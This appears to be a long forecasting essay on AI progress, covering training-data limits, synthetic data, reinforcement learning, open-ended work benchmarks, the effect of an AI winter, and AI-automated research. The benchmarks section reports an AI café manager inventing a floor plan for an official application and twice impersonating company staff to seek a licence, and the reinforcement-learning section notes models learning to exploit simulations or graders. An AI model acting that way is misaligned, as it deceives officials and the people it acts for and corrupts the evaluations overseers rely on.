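Hoffmann and colleagues found that k was about 20 for dense models, and Meta later measured 40 for Llama 3. Nesov cites a 2025 paper that found k to be about three times as high when an eighth of the parameters are active, and six times as high when one in 32 is. The formula then gives these needs for the training runs that Nesov expected to be possible in 2026 and 2028:

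| Kind of model | k | Tokens for 4e27 FLOP (2026) | Tokens for 5e28 FLOP (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, early estimate | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 estimate | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| One in 8 parameters active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One in 32 parameters active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

In 2026, a mixture-of-experts model with one in 32 parameters active would need more training data than the whole effective stock, two years before a dense model would. In 2028, a developer would have to repeat 100 trillion good tokens 14 times, and Nesov doubts this would work well.

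Recent models suggest that the last row is realistic. DeepSeek's larger model and the models in *Kimi K2* (2025) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) each have about one in 32 of their parameters active. Their developers trained them on about 670, 480 and 1,300 tokens per active parameter, respectively, well above Nesov's 240. They probably did this to make the models cheaper to run, since a smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one.

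Still, developers can train such a model despite a shortage of text. The training becomes less efficient, and at some point a dense model becomes the better use of the same compute. Nesov's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect smaller gains from each increase in compute than to expect a halt.

### Repeated text

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 rule that training on the same text about four times is almost as good as having four times as much text. Further repetition brings meaningful gains up to about 16 passes, and the gains stop at 40. Both the 300-trillion estimate and Nesov's calculations rely on the 2023 work.

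Newer experiments suggest that the rule is too generous for large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and extended the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

Here D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each one compared with a fresh token. As a developer adds more of these tokens, η falls and their total value approaches a ceiling. With the constants that Qin and colleagues fitted and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, endless repetition adds at most four times the value of the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only about 0.3 times for a model with 300 billion.

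If that is right, repetition would multiply a leading developer's text by about 1.3, instead of by two to five, and the effective stock would be roughly 65 trillion to 260 trillion tokens. The exact figure is unreliable because the calculation extrapolates to a model 500 times larger than any in the experiments. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated text, memorizing it instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

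Better training methods could recover some of the loss. That paper reports that strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, cuts overfitting by about 70%. Kim and colleagues combined it with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. But they used only 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek's training set is 165,000 times larger.

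### Images, video and private messages

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that images, video and audio could triple the supply of training data. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, that would delay the shortage by only 15 months. According to Villalobos and colleagues, adding private messages and closed social media would delay it by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and rival companies control different parts of this data.

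In these figures, an image or a second of video counts as about 30 tokens of text. Nobody knows whether a model learns as much about writing or reasoning from it as from that much text. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) offers some encouragement, since it found that training on text and images together from an early stage improved the model's performance on both.

### Text that models write

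A model can also write training text, known as synthetic data, for other models. AI companies already use a great deal of compute to have models rephrase web pages, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025).

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the largest controlled comparison of synthetic and web text. When a third of the training text was rephrased and the rest was unaltered web text, models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. But rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and model-written textbooks were worse. Training on the textbooks also showed signs of model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output lose variety and rare knowledge. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text, although the largest one tested had only 3 billion parameters.

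A more recent paper, *It's All Training* (2026), used synthetic text alone. It turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, and trained a 600-million-parameter model on them. It also trained two otherwise identical models on Wikipedia and on educational documents. With about the same compute, the model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests. That model came within 5 points of a Qwen model of the same size that had trained on more than 100 times as many tokens, but it did much worse on questions that require broad knowledge of the web.

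The experiment shows that a small model can learn efficiently from well-chosen synthetic text. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, because the researchers used a much stronger model's output to train the programs that wrote the text. A company that already has the strongest model has no better one to use, so it needs some other way to tell which of its model's outputs are worth learning from.

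### How automatic checks replace text

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards provides one. A typical round of training works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, for example writing a program 16 times.
2. A computer checks each attempt, for example by running the program on test cases.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures less likely.

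The model writes all the attempts, so the developer needs tasks and reliable checks but little new human text. If all 16 attempts fail, the model has nothing to imitate, so it helps to reward partial progress, such as passing some test cases. Wiblin reports that METR and others have found that the amount of feedback available in a field is the best single predictor of how fast AI improves there.

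DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, then trained one model to imitate them all.

In a 2025 essay, Nesov doubted that the method could create new abilities. The essay cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that training had made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, the original model's abilities would limit what the method could achieve.

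The mathematics results of autumn 2026 make a low limit hard to believe, at least for work that a computer can check. A model that could only repeat its predecessor's occasional successes would be unlikely to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also had more compute for training and for each problem.

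Most jobs lack a quick and reliable way to check the work. A manager's decision may take months to pay off, and even then it can be unclear whether the decision or luck was responsible. Real trials are also expensive: the Stockholm café that an AI managed lost about $16,000 in two months. A developer that ran 1,000 such cafés for training would lose about $16 million and wait two months for 1,000 results, whereas a coding model can attempt a task 1,000 times for little more than the cost of computing.

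A developer could use a simulation instead, or have another model grade the work. Both give fast feedback, but the trained model may learn to exploit flaws in the simulation or to produce work that the grader scores highly even when it isn't good.

### Tests of open-ended work

Wiblin compared several tests of less structured work in July 2026. They range from short, well-defined assignments to running a real business.

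| Test | What the AI has to do | Results by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Complete specific computer tasks from 44 professions, which people with at least 14 years' experience designed | The best model beat people about 40% of the time in September 2025; graders now prefer the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 a year earlier and $10,000 now; a good human player could make over $60,000 |
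| AI Village | Carry out real projects, such as raising money and organizing events | $2,000 for charity, 23 people at an event, $200 of merchandise sold and 98 newsletter subscribers |
| Andon Labs' café | Manage a real café in Stockholm | $10,378 in sales; bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Andon Labs' shop | Manage a real shop in San Francisco | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent |
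| AA-Briefcase | Do a month of work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganized files | The best model, Claude Fable, completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

GDPval shows that models can do well on professional work outside programming when the assignment is clearly defined. The models have probably improved less than their scores suggest, because people graded the answers in 2025 and AI graders produced the latest figures. But AI graders' own preference for the human answers also weakened within a year, so the models have certainly improved.

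The models did much worse when they had to decide what to do. In the vending machine simulation, they rarely stopped to work out a winning strategy, which oddly relies on persuading suppliers to nearly give their goods away. Some newer models scored lower because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically. In the AI Village, models spent too much time planning and too little carrying out the plans. The AI running the café sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, invented a floor plan for an official application, and twice impersonated Andon Labs employees to try to get an alcohol license.

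The AA-Briefcase score understates the models' ability, because a single omission fails a task. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would complete only 3% of tasks. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would complete 36%, so the score could rise very quickly as models improve. An employer might find a model useful long before it could be trusted with the whole job.

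METR's tests in November, in which models designed no useful evaluations, suggest that a large gap remained in the autumn.

### How to measure whether the gap is closing

Nobody has established how much training on checkable tasks improves work that a computer can't check, and existing tests can't show which kind of work is improving faster. Balances in the vending machine simulation grew about tenfold in a year, and time horizons on coding tasks have been growing about eightfold a year, but these growth rates can't be compared directly because one measures simulated dollars and the other measures hours of programming.

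Researchers could measure time horizons on open-ended work. They would collect tasks from real jobs, record how long experienced employees take, and have experts judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. They would then repeat the test with each new generation of models and compare the growth in time horizons with the growth in coding.

Suppose the best model had a time horizon of 16 hours for coding and one hour for open-ended work, a difference of four doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, open-ended work would stay 16 months behind. If the horizon for open-ended work doubled only every eight months, it would take 32 months to reach 16 hours. By then the coding horizon would be over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The gap would narrow only if the horizon for open-ended work doubled faster than the one for coding.

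Even this test would not show whether training on checkable tasks had caused the improvement, because each new generation of models also differs in size, training text and other respects. A developer could find out by giving one of two copies of a model extra training on code and mathematics, then testing both on open-ended work. If the extra training helped little, developers would have to find reliable feedback separately for each open-ended field, such as management or law, and progress in those fields could stall while AI kept getting better at programming.

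## How long a slowdown would delay transformative AI

A fall in spending, a shortage of chips or a ban on data centers would leave AI developers with less compute than forecasters expect. In a simple model from 2025, AI progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth. If spending on chips halved and stayed at that level, a milestone 14 months away would take about three years under that model. The effect on a forecast made today is smaller because an AI winter might never happen. It also depends on what causes the winter.

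### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start with an equation for AI's abilities:

Y = F(A × C)

- Y is the time horizon at 50% success.
- C is the compute used for training.
- A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute.
- F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

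Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. In the model, this means that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage, which the researchers' estimates imply is about 37%.

The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

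growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments raise this growth rate, but better algorithms lower it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The growth rate settles down when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

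growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too, and each takes twice as long to double. Compute that had been growing fourfold a year would then grow twofold. The table applies this with the paper's rough estimate of 0.95 for λ/β.

| | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
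| Yearly gain from algorithms | 3.7x | 1.9x |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 15x | 3.9x |
| Yearly growth in time horizon | 3.4x | 1.85x |
| Time horizon doubles every | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |

The slowdown in compute delays progress both by shrinking training runs and by limiting the experiments researchers can run to improve algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3.7-fold a year despite the slowdown, the time horizon would double every 9.1 months instead of every 13.6.

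### Whether research depends on compute

About half of the predicted slowdown therefore comes from the assumption that compute, not labor, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable. It also rules out AI researchers continuing to speed up progress without more chips.

This has some support. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also expects that developers with less compute will run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos that the company considers compute much more important to its research than the number of staff.

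Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In a winter, companies would probably also hire fewer people, which would bring the figure back toward 50%.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to train and release a new AI system, and it assumes the balance between experiments and harder ideas adjusts quickly. These simplifications matter most in the first months of a slowdown, when developers would still be releasing systems based on earlier research.

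### How well the model fits

To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores and had 30 data points in all.

If the equation is right, the time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should rise in a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted the points with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute raised the R² to 0.949.

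This is fairly good evidence for the first equation across about a 10,000-fold range of compute, but it comes from only two families. It cannot test the second equation, because the algorithms within a family don't change. The researchers also used the fitted slope to estimate that algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year. That is close to an earlier estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

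Some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve that allowed for it fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicted much longer delays. If longer time horizons need ever larger increases in compute, a shortage of compute causes a longer delay the further AI has to go.

### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. They compared the result with a scenario in which compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate.

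| Milestone | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | About 7 years |

A slowdown would delay harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them would happen after growth slows. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would come one year late, in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come four years late, in 2036.

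These dates are already outdated. The paper assumed that time horizons double every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that they have doubled every 130.8 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. At that rate, AI could complete one-month tasks with 50% success by late 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

The faster doubling is also a problem for the model, because compute growth did not speed up to match. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, because developers began with very little of it and could expand it quickly. The LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers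 nonprofit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. Growth could therefore slow again even without a chip shortage, and forecasters might wrongly attribute the slowdown to one.

### A winter in numbers

A winter would do more than slow the growth of spending. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. After several years of such growth, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all installed computing power. As an illustration, if the installed total is 100, the latest year's sales are 60. Another year of the boom would add 150 and bring the total to 250.

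Now suppose that spending halves and stays at that level, while a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Sales in the first year of the winter are then 60 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 42.

| | New chips in the boom | Total in the boom | New chips in the winter | Total in the winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 150 | 250 | 42 | 142 |
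| Year 2 | 375 | 625 | 59 | 201 |
| Year 3 | 938 | 1,563 | 82 | 283 |

The stock keeps growing during the winter, but by about 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. After three years, it is less than a fifth of what it would have been. Retiring chips after five years would lower the winter total by only about 6%, because the industry had so few chips five years earlier.

In September 2026 the best models had time horizons of over 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Going from 16 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months if each takes four months. The stock of chips would grow 2.8-fold in that time in the boom, but the same growth would take almost 36 months in the winter. If the time horizon depends on compute as the model predicts, the winter would delay the one-month time horizon by about 22 months.

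The next table repeats the calculation for other paths of spending.

| Spending on chips | Months to one-month tasks at 50% success | Months to one-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| The boom continues | 13.5 | 23 |
| Grows 20% a year | 19 | 34 |
| Stays flat | 22 | 43 |
| Halves for two years, then chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year again | 31 | 45 |
| Halves and stays there | 36 | 62 |

A winter that ends can delay transformative AI little more than a long period of flat spending would. After two years of winter, better chips have brought sales back to 59, almost where they began. If the boom then resumes, the industry follows its old path about two years late, and no milestone is delayed by much more than two years. With flat spending the delay keeps growing, from nine months for the easier milestone in the table to 20 months for the harder one.

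### How far to trust the calculation

The estimated delay from a lasting winter depends most on how fast algorithms improve. If researchers kept improving them at the old rate despite having fewer chips, progress that would have taken 13.5 months would take about 20, a delay of six or seven months instead of 22. The actual delay would probably fall between these two figures, since researchers can work on some ideas with small experiments but have to test others at full size.

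The result also depends on the starting rates. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, one-month tasks would be almost two years away in the boom and more than five years away in the winter. The calculation also uses the growth of the world's chips, but the leading developers have been increasing their own compute faster, by about fourfold a year. If the four-month doubling time required that fourfold growth, a fall to 1.4-fold would be a larger slowdown, and one-month tasks would be about 56 months away.

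Developers could partly offset a slowdown in compute growth by renting chips from struggling neoclouds, or by moving chips from serving customers to research. When compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, doubling the share that goes to research increases research compute as much as about two years of growth would. But a developer can do this only once, and it would lose revenue just when investors had become scarce.

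AI with a one-month time horizon would also not be transformative. In a LessWrong comment titled *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, METR's Thomas Kwa likens a one-month task to a new hire's first project. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Transformative AI probably requires a time horizon longer than one month, where the model predicts longer delays and nobody has tested its predictions.

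### A winter as a cause and as evidence

An AI winter can change a forecast because losing money slows the work, and because the reason investors withdrew may show that AGI was further away than forecasters thought. One answer in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this distinction between finance as an input to AGI and finance as an indicator of it.

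If higher interest rates caused an AI winter, lenders could earn more elsewhere, data center projects would stop being profitable, and developers would buy fewer chips. None of this would suggest that AI's methods are failing, so a forecaster should add the delay from lost compute and leave other beliefs unchanged. The same is true if a conflict over Taiwan or export controls on rare earths caused the crash.

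A winter caused by disappointing AI would be different, because progress would have slowed before funding fell, and renewed funding alone would not revive it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian that "there is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" (Milmo). He thought this could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect AI to keep advancing at its current pace.

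An invented example illustrates the size of the two effects. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough for transformative AI. If they are enough, it has a 70% chance of arriving by some date. If they are not, it has a 10% chance. The overall chance is 40%. The forecaster estimates that a winter would slow progress enough to cut the 70% and 10% chances by two fifths, to 42% and 6%.

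| | Chance that current methods are enough | Chance of arrival by the date |
|---|---|---|
| No winter | 50% | 40% |
| Winter caused by interest rates | 50% | 24% |
| Winter caused by disappointing AI | 25% | 15% |

The last row assumes that such a winter is three times as likely if current methods fall short as if they are enough. Seeing one therefore lowers the chance that current methods are enough from 50% to 25%. Slower progress accounts for 16 points of the fall from 40% to 15%, and the lower chance that current methods are enough accounts for the other 9.

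Real crashes are harder to classify, because a technology can improve quickly and still disappoint investors. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* recalls that telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable around 2000 in the belief that internet traffic was growing about tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Several cable companies went bankrupt, even though doubling every year would have been excellent growth in almost any other industry. The crash showed that investors had expected too much, but it was poor evidence that the internet would fail.

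AI investors could make a similar mistake. If AI revenue grew 50% a year, instead of the 78% Capital Economics thinks the spending requires, lenders could lose a lot of money while AI became steadily more useful. A forecaster would learn more from benchmarks, revenue and tests of open-ended work than from share prices. The forum answer makes a similar point and adds that anyone who forecasts a later date after a crash should also be willing to forecast an earlier one after a boom.

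A fall in share prices might not reduce the supply of compute. In an exchange on Benjamin Todd's Substack, one participant argues that a burst bubble would slow progress in both compute and algorithms. Another participant agrees that this would happen if investment in compute fell far and stayed low, but points out that stocks could crash without investment falling much, since the hyperscalers have other income.

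### Combining the probabilities

A forecast made before anyone knows whether there will be a winter has to combine both possibilities:

total chance = (chance of no winter × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of winter × chance of arrival with one)

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI winter before some date, and that transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by then without a winter and a 15% chance with one. The overall chance of transformative AI by that date is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. The possibility of a winter lowers the forecast by five percentage points, while an actual winter would lower it by 25.

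| What changes | Chance of winter | Arrival without winter | Arrival with winter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 40% | 15% | 35% |
| Winter is very unlikely | 5% | 40% | 15% | 39% |
| Winter is twice as likely | 40% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Winter does less harm | 20% | 40% | 24% | 37% |
| Winter rules out arrival | 20% | 40% | 0% | 32% |
| Progress is faster without a winter | 20% | 60% | 15% | 51% |
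| Progress is slower without a winter | 20% | 20% | 15% | 19% |

The total depends mostly on the chance of arrival without a winter. Changing that chance by 20 points moves the total by 16, while even a winter that made arrival impossible would lower the starting estimate by only another three points. People who disagree about whether current methods are enough will therefore disagree far more about the date than people who disagree about the financial markets. If a winter were close to certain, the total would instead depend mainly on the chance of arrival with one.

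These estimates are not independent. If AI improves quickly, transformative AI is more likely to arrive early, and revenue will probably grow quickly too, which makes a winter less likely. A forecaster who raises one estimate should usually reconsider the others.

A winter that begins a few months before the date can hardly affect whether transformative AI arrives by then, because developers will already have the chips they need. The chance of winter in the formula should therefore cover only winters that begin early enough to matter. A forecaster who starts from a published probability also has to check whether it already allows for a funding collapse, to avoid counting a winter twice.

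### Why forecasts put so much probability before 2030

Even without a winter, many forecasters expect compute to grow more slowly after about 2030. An 80,000 Hours article suggests that the production of lithography machines might limit growth in the world's chip output to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, compute would grow by only about 50% a year. The article estimates that progress which used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the number of researchers also slowed dramatically.

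The next few years are unusually important because progress is expected to slow after them. In a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter?*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that companies could not afford the $500 billion training run that cost trends imply for 2030. If radical automation has not happened by then, he expects progress to taper off, which "stretches out a lot of probability mass into the future".

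Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much effective compute transformative AI needs, and so gives each of the next ten tenfold increases a 10% chance of being the one that reaches it. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has been growing about fourfold a year and algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year, so effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year.

Four years at this rate, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, cover 4.3 tenfold increases in effective compute and give a 43% chance of success. If compute then grows 50% a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows only about 2.1-fold a year. The decade from 2031 to 2040 covers 3.2 tenfold increases and adds 32 percentage points, leaving 25% for after 2040. The chance of success falls from almost 11 percentage points a year to about 3, although the forecaster considers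 every tenfold increase equally promising. Without the slowdown, the same beliefs would put all of the probability before mid-2036.

Published forecasts put much of the probability in the next decade but leave a substantial chance of a longer wait. 80,000 Hours gives roughly 40% to transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, though it warns that these numbers could easily move by 25 percentage points. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032, but his forecast doesn't reach 90% until 2085, more than 50 years later.

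Brendan Halstead's August forecast, in the update by Lifland and colleagues, shows how quickly the yearly chance of an Automated Coder falls. The last column below gives the average yearly chance that someone develops one, given that nobody has done so before that year.

| Period | Probability | Yearly chance if it has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2030 | 60% | 24% |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 20% | 13% |
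| January 2035 to January 2050 | 10% | 4.5% |

Slower growth in compute explains only part of this decline. If developers have used thousands of times more effective compute by 2035 and still have no Automated Coder, building one is probably harder than it looked.

A forecast of this shape is especially sensitive to a winter in the next few years. In the invented example, a winter that cut compute growth to 1.4-fold in 2027 and 2028 would lower the chance of success by the end of 2030 from 43% to 27%. A complete halt in the growth of effective compute in 2031 and 2032 would take only about six points off the chance of success, because growth would already be slow.

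An early winter might reduce that probability only slightly, because AI could still take a larger share of the world's chip production afterward. If investors returned in 2029 and the fast growth then lasted until the end of 2032, the chance of success by that date would be 48%, compared with almost 50% without the winter. This would require chipmakers to keep building factories through two years of weak demand, but TSMC was slow to expand even during the boom.

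## Whether AI research done by AI could offset a slowdown

If algorithms improve only as fast as developers add compute, a lasting AI winter could delay transformative AI by years. AI that does AI research might improve algorithms faster than that, using the chips companies already own. In 2026, AI did much of the engineering in AI research but was poor at inventing new methods. Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas.

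### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". The current version of the argument needs no new hardware:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research without people.
2. The AI researchers find better algorithms.
3. With better algorithms, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
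4. Those researchers find still better algorithms.

Ideas get harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if research power grows by a larger factor each round than the work required. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and doubles the efficiency of algorithms, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The second round then takes nine months if it requires 1.5 times as much work as the first, and 18 months if it requires three times as much.

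| Work needed, compared with the round before | Length of rounds 1 to 5, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 37 months |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 41, 61 | 158 months |

Five rounds make algorithms 32 times as efficient, which is equivalent to two and a half years of compute growing fourfold a year. In the top row, the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into four years. In practice some limit would prevent this, but progress could become extremely fast first. In the bottom row, the feedback loop weakens, and developers would again need more chips to maintain their pace.

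Researchers usually estimate which row applies by checking whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research inputs behind them (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimate the ratio of the two rates at 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. But their estimate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that, if research compute grew fourfold a year, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6, and the loop might fade quickly or explode. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize". In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that experts at a workshop also disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to rapid acceleration.

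### Whether AI researchers would wait for chips

The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need compute. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week and enough staff to design 80. If AI researchers could design 800 a week, the company could still run only 100, up from 80.

Better judgment about which experiments to run could still help. If 100 experiments are run a week and one in 20 leads to a useful improvement, they produce five improvements a week. If the AI researchers can choose ideas well enough that one in ten works, the same chips produce ten. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing needed for small experiments. But methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, and only a large training run can show whether they do.

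Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which the company asked AI agents to find out how well a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' success in cheap, small-scale experiments did not remove the need for expensive tests on larger models.

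In a slowdown, developers would also be tempted to move chips from experiments to training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would protect the next few models, but it would leave AI researchers with less compute for finding better algorithms.

Anthropic thinks that if AI learned to build its successors without people, the pace of AI progress would depend on the supply of compute and on how fast AI found more efficient ways to use it. The main disagreement is therefore over how far efficiency can replace chips, which nobody has measured well.

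### Limits that more chips would not remove

Some research steps have to happen in order. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat. The steps of a training run also have to happen in order, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not make a single long experiment much shorter.

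AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell calls the tools for dividing and combining research parallelization technology, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example. At any moment, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. That leads to three possible outcomes:

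| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to the loop |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | It explodes, as the usual models predict |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | It explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Progress is faster than before but does not keep accelerating |

Copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their results. But they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

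If a company already has more AI researchers than it can use at once, it gains little from extra chips to run more of them, so losing those chips in a winter would barely slow its research. Trammell proposes measuring this limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

Retraining adds another delay, because many new algorithms make AI researchers better only after a developer has trained a new model with them. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model left this delay out until August 2026, and adding it made very fast progress less likely. In the example above, if retraining adds three months to each round, the five rounds in the top row take 52 months instead of 37, and no later round can take less than three months. If each round still only doubled efficiency, algorithms could improve at most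 16-fold a year, which is very fast but no longer an explosion.

Halstead also allowed for unforeseen delays by giving a 25% chance that the step from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI would take at least six months, even when the model predicted a shorter time.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

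Anthropic also runs a standard test of how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use. Those algorithms leave much less room for easy gains than the code in this test.

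Anthropic's test of research judgment is more relevant to the loop. The company found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models only the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

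Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that Mythos has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. In 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win more than half of all comparisons only if people chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence, because it shows improvement on the same kind of question.

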